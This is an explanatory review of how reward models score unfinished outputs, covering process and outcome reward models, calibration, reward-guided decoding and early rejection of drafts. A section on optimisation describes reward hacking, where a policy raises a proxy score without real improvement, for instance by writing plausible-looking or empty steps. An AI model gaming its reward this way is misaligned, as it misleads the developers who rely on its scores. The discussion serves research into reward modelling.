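# How reliable are reward models when they score unfinished outputs?

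## What a score for unfinished work can mean

A reward model is trained to give an output a numerical score meant to reflect its quality or correctness. Developers use these scores to train language models and image generators, and to choose between their outputs. Most reward models learn from finished work, but developers often apply them to unfinished work, such as half an answer, the first steps of a proof, a program without its last function, or an image that is still partly noise. Whether the scores for unfinished work are reliable depends first on what they are supposed to measure, and researchers disagree about that.

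The model that produces the outputs is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual arrangement for mathematics. The policy takes the problem and the steps written so far, called the *prefix*, and writes the next step. A separate reward model scores complete or partial solutions.

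Developers can also prompt a general language model, called a *judge model*, to grade the output instead of using a trained reward model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), describes how the two differ. A judge model writes an assessment, and software extracts the score from the text. To build a typical reward model, developers take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs one number.

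### Why score work before it is finished

One reason to score unfinished work is to steer generation. In beam search, as *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes it, the system keeps a small number of prefixes, samples several possible next steps from each, scores every resulting prefix, and continues only from the highest-scoring ones. Steering does not always help. When Uesato and colleagues chose after each step instead of choosing among complete solutions, final-answer error rose by one to two percentage points.

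Scores on prefixes can also save computation, since a system that recognises a weak draft early need not finish it. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared generating 16 solutions for every problem with an adaptive method. The adaptive method stops once one candidate is reliably ahead, and otherwise returns to a doubtful prefix and generates a new continuation from it. It used up to 33.57% fewer tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) and got more final answers right.

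The remaining reason to score unfinished work is training. A single reward at the end of a long solution gives little indication of which steps deserve credit or blame, and rewards for individual steps are meant to provide that information. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on questions from MetaMATH, a set of math problems, with a reward either at the end of each solution or after each step. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 81.8% with end-of-solution rewards and to 84.1% with step rewards.

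### How reward models learn from finished outputs

For chat and other open-ended tasks, the training data usually consist of pairs. An annotator reads two complete answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, gives the standard way of turning such choices into scores, the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the model takes the probability that an annotator prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ to be

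$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

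over all pairs in the data. For example, if the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the model puts the probability of that preference at $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give exactly the same probability and the same loss. As Liu and colleagues point out, the loss constrains only differences between scores and leaves their absolute level free.

A developer cannot tell from a score of 2 whether half an answer is going well, because the score is neither a probability nor a grade. The model will still score half-answers, but its training data contain no comparisons between two of them, or between a half-answer and a complete one, so the loss does not determine how those scores should relate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes a related mismatch even for complete outputs: the reward model learns to reproduce comparisons,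 but developers then use it to train a policy, which may be worse than it could be as a result.

Where software can check the final answer, developers can use labels in place of comparisons. Uesato and colleagues compared two kinds of label. For an *outcome reward model*, every step of a sampled solution gets the same label, which records whether the final answer was right. For a *process reward model*, the label after each step records whether the steps so far are correct, and people supply it by marking the first major mistake. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected many more of these process labels, about 800,000, on harder problems from the MATH dataset. Their dataset, PRM800K, is still a common reference for human judgement of reasoning steps.

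An outcome reward model is trained only on the results of finished outputs, but its training may still involve many prefixes. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) describes a model that predicts the final result after every token of the solution, and Lightman and colleagues trained their outcome model in the same way. Suppose that 100 sampled solutions share a prefix, and 60 end correctly and are labelled 1, while the other 40 are labelled 0. The model must give the shared prefix a single score, and the usual training loss is lowest when that score is 0.6. This training therefore pushes the score towards the chance of eventual success. A chat reward model that outputs a single score at the end of a complete answer is not trained to score prefixes.

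However, the training label does not fully determine what a model learns. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome reward models' predictions agreed more closely with human labels for the steps than with the final-answer labels used in training. They caution that this may be specific to GSM8K.

### Three quantities behind one number

A half-finished proof might contain an error that the solver repairs in 60% of its continuations, reaching a correct proof each time. In the other 40%, the error stands. At least three scores for this half-proof are defensible.

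*Correctness so far* is 0 because the prefix contains a mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) gives a formal version in which the label applies to the whole prefix rather than the latest step. Later steps inherit an error, so it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be correct on its own. A prefix with an error therefore stays incorrect however it continues, and scoring prefixes in this sense is the same task as finding the first error.

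*Success probability* is 0.6. For a problem $x$, a prefix $s_{\le t}$ and a policy $\pi$ that continues from it,

$$q^{\pi}(x, s_{\le t}) = \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\big(\text{the final output is correct} \mid x, s_{\le t}\big).$$

When outputs are graded instead of marked right or wrong, the corresponding quantity is the expected final score, which is the average grade of the finished outputs that the policy would produce from this point. *AgentPRM* (2025) applies the same definition outside mathematics, to tasks in which a language model takes a series of actions towards a goal. It scores each action by the expected success that follows it.

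*The best result still reachable* is 1, since at least one continuation ends in a correct proof. This quantity is not very informative for written reasoning, because a solver with enough room can usually abandon its work and start again. It becomes informative when something prevents the solver from starting again, such as a length limit or an action that the policy cannot undo.

The three can come apart in other ways as well:

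| Half-finished proof | Correctness so far | Success probability | Best result still reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error, which the solver repairs in 60% of continuations | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Contains no error, but the solver completes the hard part in only 10% of continuations | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Contains an error, and the length limit leaves no room to repair it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The order of the top two rows depends on which quantity the score measures, because the error-free proof is more correct so far but the flawed one is more likely to succeed.

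Researchers use the term "process reward" for both correctness so far and success probability, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) acknowledges in a footnote. Some work also mixes in reachability. For example, Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to count a step as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution.

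Researchers disagree about which quantity a process reward model should estimate. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, hold that it should judge the current step as it stands, and they class a model that forecasts eventual success as a value model instead. Setlur and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that step rewards are meant to help the policy reach correct answers, and that a policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way there.

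Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the choice of training labels should depend on how the reward model will be used. They trained one model on success labels and another on human correctness labels. The model trained on success labels was slightly better at picking the best of eight complete solutions, with 65.9% average accuracy against 64.9%, although a simple majority vote reached 66.2%. The model trained on human labels was much better at locating the first error, scoring 56.5 against 40.1 on a scale from 0 to 100, even though it had less than a third as much training data.

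### Success depends on who continues

Whether unfinished work is correct so far depends only on the text, but its probability of success also depends on the policy that completes it. If a weaker solver repaired the error in our half-proof only 5% of the time, the same text should get a success score of 0.05.

Setlur and colleagues point out that a very capable solver can succeed from both good and bad steps, so its success rate hardly distinguishes them. Suppose it finishes correctly from the flawed half-proof 98% of the time and from an error-free version 99% of the time. The error then lowers the score by only 0.01. A very weak solver is no more informative, because it fails from both. To address this, Setlur and colleagues reward *progress*, the change in success probability from before a step to after it, and measure that change with a solver other than the policy in training.

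Researchers can't observe a success probability directly, so they usually estimate it by sampling completions, called *rollouts*, from the prefix and checking whether each reaches the right answer. Wang and colleagues derive two labels from the rollouts. If $K$ of $N$ rollouts reach the right answer, the soft label is $K/N$. The hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise.

The soft label estimates the probability of success from a small sample of rollouts. If the true probability is 0.6, the share of successes in 16 rollouts has a standard error of about 0.12, so a second batch could easily give 0.5 or 0.7. Li and colleagues argue that standard training uses this noisy share as if it were the true probability. Their reward model outputs both an estimate of the success probability and a measure of how concentrated the plausible values are around it. They train it on the count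 of successes instead of the share alone. When they used both outputs to choose among 16 solutions, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with a standard process reward model, depending on the underlying language model.

The hard label is closer to the best result still reachable, and more rollouts bring it closer. A prefix from which the solver succeeds 10% of the time has a 34% chance of a positive label with four rollouts and a 57% chance with eight. Wang and colleagues checked hard labels against 160 steps they had annotated by hand. Agreement was 86% with four rollouts but fell with more, which they attribute to flawed steps receiving positive labels.

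That check used grade-school problems. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found much lower agreement between hard labels and human ones on a test portion of PRM800K, between 61.0% and 66.5% across seven solvers, in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. They then had a judge model look for rollouts that reached the right answer by explicitly correcting the step in question, and counted those as failures. Agreement rose to between 66.7% and 69.3%, so repaired errors explain only part of the disagreement. Rollouts can also fail after a good step, and this kind of filter can't remove those cases.

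A reward model trained on one policy's rollouts estimates that policy's chances of success. If developers use it to train a different policy, or the same policy over many rounds, the estimate gradually stops describing the model that is continuing the work.

### Accuracy and calibration

Once developers have decided what a score should estimate, one way to check it is *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the better output receives the higher score. It is the natural measure for a Bradley-Terry model, and it is enough when the scores are used only to pick the best output.

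*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives 0.8 to a hundred prefixes, about eighty of them should go on to succeed. The *expected calibration error* measures departures from this. As LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, define it, one sorts the $n$ predictions into bins of similar value, usually ten, and takes the average gap between prediction and outcome, weighted by the size of the bin:

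$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{mean prediction in } B_m - \text{observed frequency in } B_m\,\big|.$$

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between each prediction $p_i$ and its outcome $o_i$, where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both.

A reward model can rank unfinished solutions perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose five of ten half-finished solutions will succeed, and a reward model gives 0.95 to each of those five and 0.85 to each of the others. Its ranking accuracy is 100%, since every success scores above every failure. But its average prediction is 0.90, and only half of the solutions succeed. The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.45, and the Brier score is about 0.36. A forecaster who had no information and always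 answered 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25 and a calibration error of zero.

Whether this is a problem depends on how the score is used. A developer who keeps the top-scoring half of the drafts keeps all the successes and none of the failures, but one who discards only drafts scored below 0.5 discards nothing and finishes five drafts that fail. Calibration also depends on what the score is meant to measure. For the half-proof above, a score of 0.6 is exactly right as a probability of success but badly wrong as a verdict on correctness.

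Both ranking accuracy and calibration can deteriorate under *distribution shift*, a difference between a model's training inputs and the inputs it now receives. LeVine and colleagues tested this on a reward model for English summaries by machine-translating its inputs into French, Spanish and German. They measured the calibration of the model's confidence in choosing between two summaries. With the original English material, ranking accuracy was 72.3% and calibration error was 14.5%. When the summaries were translated but the source texts stayed in English, accuracy fell to 65.7% and calibration error rose to 20.0%. When only the source texts were translated, accuracy fell only to 70.3%, and calibration error fell to 10.8%.

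The same researchers also corrupted words at random, at increasing rates. Light corruption of the summaries reduced accuracy faster than confidence, which left the model overconfident. Under heavy corruption, confidence dropped as well, and calibration recovered. They did not test truncated text, but an unfinished answer to an ordinary prompt is a shift in the response, and this model was more fragile to response shifts than to prompt shifts. Fluent prose that stops halfway is presumably closer to light corruption than to heavy corruption.

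### When something optimises against the score

*Reward hacking* means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal condition for when it can do harm. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average reward of a policy under the proxy, that is, the score in use, and $J_2(\pi)$ its average under the true objective. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

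$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. In their example, the owner of a cleaning robot values three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning just the attic earns a proxy reward of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0, even though the true reward is 1 for the attic and 2 for the other two rooms together.

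Skalse and colleagues prove that when every possible policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, a pair of reward functions is hackable unless one of them is constant. As they acknowledge, this result is about what could happen. It does not show that a given training run will find a policy change that raises one reward while lowering the other.

A reward model's rare errors can matter much more when its scores are used for optimisation than when they are used for measurement. Suppose that a reward model is right about 99 prefixes in every 100, but gives the remaining one, which is worthless, the highest score of all. It is still excellent for measurement, because the rare mistake barely affects an average. But if a developer samples 100 prefixes and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a misjudged prefix is 63%, because that is the chance that the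 sample contains at least one. Selecting the highest-scoring of $N$ outputs is known as *best-of-N*. Training can make the problem worse, since it changes the policy so that such prefixes become more common. Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern from earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rise together for a time, after which the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

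Scoring unfinished work gives an optimiser more to exploit, because every step gets a score, not only the end result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that if a process reward model favours plausible-looking steps over valid ones, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

An accurate score can also mislead if it estimates the wrong quantity. A policy rewarded for making no mistakes so far can restate the question without losing reward. Lightman and colleagues saw a similar problem in an early phase of data collection, when annotators extended solutions one acceptable step at a time. Some solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable statements that made hardly any progress towards an answer. Scoring by a capable solver's probability of success has the same weakness. Setlur and colleagues note that an empty step taken from a promising position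 still receives a high score, because the solver can succeed from there anyway.

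## Chat reward models that steer an answer word by word

In guided decoding, developers use a chat reward model to steer a language model while it is still writing, even though the reward model was trained only on complete answers. The technique is appealing because developers can change the language model's behaviour by swapping the reward model, without retraining the language model.

### Choosing each token by its reward

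Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, describe a simple version. At each step the language model $\pi$ proposes its $k$ most likely next tokens. The system attaches each candidate $v$ to the answer so far, $y_{<t}$, and the reward model scores the lengthened prefix. The candidates are then ranked by

$$s(v) = \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + w \cdot r(x, y_{<t}, v),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and the weight $w$ sets how much the reward counts. The greedy version keeps the candidate with the highest $s$, while a second version samples a candidate with a probability that grows with $s$. The system then moves on to the next token. With $w = 0$ the reward has no influence.

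Suppose the language model gives one candidate token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.2, so their log-probabilities differ by about 1.1. With $w = 1.5$, the less likely token wins if its prefix reward is more than 0.73 higher. Only differences between candidates matter, so the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley-Terry score doesn't affect which token wins. But the reward model has to distinguish between prefixes that differ only in their last token, and its training included no such comparisons.

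Khanov and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose between two chat answers based on helpfulness and harmlessness. Their reward model picked the preferred complete answer in 74.58% of validation pairs. Steering a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with it raised the average reward of the finished answers by 19.56% over greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The same reward model both steered and scored the answers, so this increase does not show that the answers were better. As a separate check, GPT-4 compared answers to 300 prompts. It rated the steered answer at least as good as the greedy one 64.33% of the time, but at least as good as one from ordinary random sampling only 54.33% of the time.

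The average reward of the finished answers rose with $w$ up to a point and then fell. If prefix rewards were good forecasts of final rewards, one would not expect heavier reliance on them to lower the final rewards. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large weight favours short-term reward at the expense of the whole answer. One of their sample answers looks like a mild case of this. Asked about materials for winter gloves, the steered model recommends leather and then produces seven sentences in a row that begin "They are also", repeating that the gloves are warm and durable. Each sentence is acceptable as an addition to the answer, but together they make a poor one. (The unsteered model did no better, since it only asked what the user meant.)

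### What the training loss leaves open

In *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove that a reward model can minimise the Bradley-Terry loss on complete answers and still give arbitrary scores to incomplete ones. This is because the loss contains only the scores of complete answers, so changing the score of a prefix does not change the loss.

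Their example is a reward model that gives zero until the last token:

$$r(x, y_{1:i}) = \begin{cases} r(x, y) & \text{if } i = |y| \\ 0 & \text{if } i < |y| \end{cases}$$

Here $y_{1:i}$ is the first $i$ tokens of the answer and $|y|$ is its full length. Such a model could rank complete answers perfectly. In guided decoding, however, every token that continues the answer would receive the same reward of zero, so the choice between them would depend only on the language model's own probabilities, as in unguided decoding.

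The reward would affect only the decision to stop, because the end-of-answer token completes the answer, which then gets its real score. Even that decision would be arbitrary, because adding 100 to the score of every complete answer leaves the loss unchanged but would make the system stop as soon as the end token appeared among the candidates.

The theorem describes what the loss permits, but training does not necessarily produce it. A reward model scores a complete answer using words that also appear in its prefixes, and it usually starts as a language model that already captures much of their meaning. An insult in the first sentence, for example, probably lowers the score even when the rest of the answer is missing. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much of a reward model's accuracy carries over to prefixes.

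### How trained reward models score prefixes

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, took pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, cut both answers to the same length, and measured how often a reward model gave the higher score to the one whose full version annotators had preferred. It did so 57% of the time at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, compared with about 50% for guessing.

They also had two strong judge models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, choose between the prefixes as they stood. The reward models agreed with these judges on more than 65% of pairs at every length. This is evidence that prefix scores are not arbitrary in practice. It also suggests that the scores reflect the quality of the text so far more than they predict which answer will win.

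The judges were also poor forecasters. Their choices matched the final human preference in fewer than 45% of pairs at 5 tokens and fewer than 65% at 50. The 5-token result can be below the 50% expected from guessing because the judges could declare a tie, which this measure counts as a failure, and many answers probably open with the same few words.

The 100% agreement with the final preference that Xie and colleagues treat as ideal is not a fair target, partly because reward models fall well short of it even on complete answers. Khanov and colleagues' model reached 74.58% on this dataset, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) reports 72.2% for another model. The comparison is rough because Xie and colleagues tested different models, but it suggests that reward models do about 10 percentage points better than guessing when they score 50 tokens, compared with 22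 to 25 points better when they score a complete answer.

A prefix also doesn't determine how good the full answer will be. Suppose that after 50 tokens half of all pairs are still evenly matched, and that in the other half the answer with the better beginning wins 80% of the time. Then no scorer could predict the winner with more than 65% accuracy.

Score consistency, the condition that Xie and colleagues want reward models to meet, has a further problem. It requires that if one complete answer scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes must score at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. Suppose opening A can lead to either an excellent or a terrible answer, and opening B, of the same length, leads to a mediocre one. A must score at least as high as B because the excellent answer beats the mediocre one, and B must score at least as high as A because the mediocre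 answer beats the terrible one, so the two openings must tie. Since most openings can end well or badly, a reward model that fully met the condition would give most of them the same score and be useless for steering.

A better target is the accuracy a reward model can reach when its training covers prefixes. Nikulkov compared ordinary reward models with ones trained on the same data but with two penalties added to the Bradley-Terry loss. One penalty is the squared gap between the score at each token and the model's final score, and the other is the squared difference between the scores at neighbouring tokens. The first penalty is smallest when each score equals the expected final score, assuming that answers continue as they do in the training data. The table shows how often each kind of model picked the preferred answer when it scored complete answers and when it scored only the first half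 of each.

| Dataset | Ordinary model, complete answers | Ordinary model, first halves | Model with penalties, complete answers | Model with penalties, first halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 72.2% | 53.3% | 72.5% | 66.1% |
| Skywork | 92.6% | 53.4% | 92.1% | 84.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 81.1% | 52.6% | 81.9% | 76.1% |

The first half of an answer evidently contains a lot of information about which answer people will prefer, but the ordinary models' scores at the halfway point captured almost none of it. A fair target for accuracy on half an answer is at least 66% on HH-RLHF and much higher on Skywork, where the two answers in a pair are easier to tell apart.

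Larger reward models do a little better. Among ordinary reward models built on Qwen3, a family of open-weight language models, the four smaller ones scored between 48.0% and 52.3% on the first halves of Skywork answers. The two largest, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, both scored 60.1%.

Nikulkov's figure of 53.3% for HH-RLHF is lower than the 60% that Xie and colleagues found at 50 tokens. The models differ, and how the score is read may also matter. Nikulkov takes the network's output at a middle token, whereas ordinary training uses only the output at the end-of-answer marker. Cutting the text and adding that marker would make the input more like a short complete answer. Studies also disagree about how well partial scores correlate with the same model's final scores. *TreeBoN* (2024) reports little correlation at a third of an answer's length, while *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025)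 reports a strong correlation.

For steering, noise from one token to the next may be a bigger problem than low average accuracy. In an ordinary reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the mean squared change in score between neighbouring tokens was 9.18, or jumps of about three points. With the added penalties it was 0.06. If scores for rival tokens at the same position vary as widely, a random three-point difference at $w = 1.5$ would be enough to select a token that is 90 times less likely under the language model. The exact figure would vary because reward models use different scales.

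Even with the penalties, the scores only approximate the expected final scores. Nikulkov found that prefixes with higher scores tended to gain more by the end of the answer, so the halfway scores understated how much the final scores would differ. The scores also can't be used as probabilities on their own, because they still have the Bradley-Terry model's arbitrary zero point.

### Training on truncated pairs

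Rashid and colleagues propose a more direct repair. They cut both answers in a pair to their first $i$ tokens, keep the original label, and apply the usual loss:

$$L_i = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w^{1:i}) - r(x, y_l^{1:i})\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Many of these labels are wrong as verdicts on the prefixes, because a good answer can start badly. Over many pairs, though, the labels acquire a clear meaning. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, Rashid and colleagues show that for two prefixes $p_1$ and $p_2$

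$$\sigma\big(r(x, p_1) - r(x, p_2)\big) = P\big(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, p_1, p_2\big).$$

The right-hand side is the probability that an answer beginning with $p_1$ beats an answer beginning with $p_2$, so a score gap of 0.4 means about a 60% chance. But this probability is for answers in the preference data, and the model being steered may continue the same prefix quite differently.

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) addresses that mismatch by using the steered model's own continuations. The method samples completions from the language model without steering, scores them with an ordinary reward model, and trains a separate prefix scorer to predict the expected final score for that particular language model. However, as Rashid and colleagues point out, every new language model needs new rollouts and a new scorer.

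The comparison used 100 prompts per task and a separate reward model to score the finished answers. Best-of-N chose among ten complete answers.

| Method | Average reward, summaries of Reddit posts | Average reward, HH-RLHF chat |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 |
| Trained on truncated pairs | 2.36 | −0.88 |
| Best-of-N | 2.2 | 0.17 |

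Most of these averages have a standard error of about 0.2. Training on truncated pairs clearly helped with summaries, but in chat its lead over ARGS was too small to mean much. Best-of-N, which scores only finished answers, was far ahead in chat, but it takes more compute because the language model has to write ten answers.

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on only the first part of each answer and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of complete answers. These models often did only slightly worse than models trained on complete answers.

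| Training data | Complete answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Using half of each answer matched or nearly matched the usual result, and on one dataset it did better. The overall results combine gains on some tasks with losses on others. With the answers in the Skywork data cut in half, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 73.2%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 77.7%.

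These results support the assumption behind truncated training, that the first half of an answer usually contains the information reflected in the preference label. They do not measure how well the models score prefixes, because all the test answers were complete. Qi and colleagues also warn that if the beginning of an answer largely determines the label, a reward model may learn to judge openings and neglect what follows. Its benchmark results could then improve while its scores move further from what people value.

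### What the repair can cost

Xie and colleagues also train on truncated pairs, but they first remove pairs whose inherited label looks wrong. A larger reward model scores both prefixes, and they keep the pair only if the preferred answer's prefix scores higher. Pairs with a wide score gap count for more in training. After this training, the largest model they retrained rose to about 65% agreement with the final preference at 50 tokens, close to what Nikulkov's method achieved on half-answers.

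Training the reward model on truncated pairs made the steered answers worse unless the pairs were filtered. GPT-4 compared answers from a steered 3-billion-parameter Llama model with unsteered ones. The steered answer won or tied in 56.33% of cases with an ordinary reward model, 46.00% with one trained on unfiltered truncated pairs, and 57.00% with one trained on filtered pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. In a sample answer about scrambled eggs, the version without filtering began repeating single verbs. Rashid and colleagues had used unfiltered pairs with some success, so whether they help seems to depend on the models and the task.

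Steering can also reduce accuracy on tasks where a single wrong token matters. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, Xie and colleagues found that ARGS with an ordinary reward model lowered accuracy from 54.0% to 45.5% for a 1-billion-parameter language model and from 61.5% to 55.0% for a 3-billion-parameter one. Their retrained reward model raised ARGS's accuracy to 52.5% and 61.0%, still slightly below the unsteered models. With the same retrained reward model, a beam search over single tokens, which ranks prefixes by reward alone, reached 57.0% and 66.0%, above the unsteered models.

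A reward model trained to score prefixes may become worse at scoring complete answers. Best-of-N can test this because it uses only the scores of complete answers. On HH-RLHF, when the retrained model chose among 64 answers, the average reward of its choices fell from 3.26 to 3.04 for the 3-billion-parameter language model and from 3.50 to 3.24 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The average reward also fell when it chose among 16 answers. However, the win-or-tie rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose in three of the four comparisons, in one case from 71.67% to 77.67%.

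These results are hard to interpret. If the rewards were measured with the original reward model, they should fall, because no other selector can beat that model at finding the answers it scores highest. Moreover, best-of-N rewards rose on summaries and math problems after retraining. The results still show that retraining a reward model for prefixes can change which complete answers it selects.

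Nikulkov's experiments show the trade-off more clearly. With a small weight on the penalty for differing from the final score, accuracy on first halves of Skywork answers rose from 53.4% to 77.9%, while accuracy on complete answers stayed at about 92.7%. With a weight 100 times larger, accuracy on complete answers fell to 72.8%, and accuracy on first halves was only 68.4%.

### Average endings and best endings

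Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* that controlled decoding and their own earlier repair can both give a lower score to the prefix that leads to the best possible answer than to another prefix.

In a hypothetical example of controlled decoding, the language model finishes opening A in one of two ways, with equal probability. One ending earns a reward of 6 and the other −6. Opening B always leads to a reward of 4. The expected final score is 0 for A and 4 for B, so the system chooses B, although the best answer begins with A.

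Truncated training can fail in the same way because it depends on how often each ending appears in the data. Suppose the data contain three comparisons, each between an answer that begins with A and one that begins with B. One excellent A answer wins its comparison, and two weak A answers lose theirs. A wins only one comparison in three, so it gets a lower score than B.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what happens after the choice. B is better if the language model will finish the answer unaided, but A is better if the steering continues and can reliably reach the good ending.

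The solution that Rashid and colleagues give in their 2024 paper for training on human feedback helps to settle which quantity a prefix score should estimate. The aim of such training is to raise the reward without moving too far from the original model. The ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each complete answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts. Working out the next-token probabilities of that policy gives the ARGS formula with $w = \beta$, but with the prefix reward replaced by

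$$V_\beta(x, p) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)} \mid x, p\big],$$

where the average runs over the original model's completions of the prefix $p$. For small $\beta$ this is close to the average ending, and for large $\beta$ it is close to the best one. Opening B is worth 4 in either case. Opening A is worth about 1.7 when $\beta = 0.1$ and about 5.3 when $\beta = 1$, so the correct choice changes with the strength of the steering. Computing $V_\beta$ exactly would mean summing over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length.

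The 2025 paper opts for the best ending. Its method, FaRMA, alternates between the usual loss on complete answers and a penalty that pushes the score of each prefix towards the highest score among its one-token extensions:

$$V(x, y_{1:i}) = \max_{v} V(x, y_{1:i}, v).$$

In theory, a prefix of the best answer then never scores below any other prefix. But the target is the best result still reachable, so it hardly differs between openings when the language model has room to recover. The maximum is also taken over the reward model's own estimates for every token in the vocabulary, including continuations that never appear in the data, so it tends to select estimates that are too high by accident.

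FaRMA nevertheless performed well in Rashid and colleagues' tests. On summaries, its average reward was 2.05, compared with 1.56 for training on truncated pairs and 1.46 for ARGS. In chat, the figures were 1.80, 1.63 and 1.41, with standard errors of almost 0.2. The clearest gain was in speed. The FaRMA reward model scores every possible next token in one pass instead of scoring each candidate separately, which cut the time to generate 100 summaries from about half an hour to five minutes.

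## Discarding weak drafts before they are finished

Best-of-N uses a lot of compute because the language model has to finish every draft. Stopping the weak ones early could avoid much of that work, and partial scores can be less accurate for this than for choosing every token. They only need to separate poor drafts from good ones after a few dozen or a few hundred tokens, and a mistake matters only when it removes a draft that would have been selected.

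### Speculative rejection

Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, start from a fact about hardware. A graphics processor (GPU) stores data for every token of every draft, so drafts take up more memory as they grow. A batch that just fits in memory when the drafts are complete leaves most of the memory empty at the start. Speculative rejection uses the spare room:

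1. Start far more drafts than the GPU could finish, possibly several thousand.
2. Continue all of them until the memory is almost full.
3. Score each draft as it stands with an ordinary reward model.
4. Drop a fixed fraction of the drafts, such as the lowest-scoring half.
5. Continue the others until the memory fills up again, and repeat the scoring and dropping until every remaining draft is complete.
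6. Return the complete draft with the highest score.

In one example, Sun and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to a prompt asking how to hack into a bank account, and scored each after 256 tokens. The answer that eventually scored highest, a refusal, scored 2.92 at that point and 8.19 when complete. Stopping every draft that scored below 2.92 would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens without changing the result. But that cutoff can only be chosen in hindsight, once the best answer's partial score is known.

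The practical test used 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. A single GPU could run best-of-N with 120 drafts. With Llama-3-8B as the language model, speculative rejection on one GPU reached an average reward for which best-of-N would have needed 16 to 32 GPUs, or roughly 1,900 to 3,800 drafts, in similar time. GPT-4 Turbo also compared the answers with those from best-of-120:

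| Win rate against best-of-120 | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-960 | 67.5% | 59.2% | 50.4% |
| Best-of-3,840 | 76.1% | 59.2% | 53.4% |
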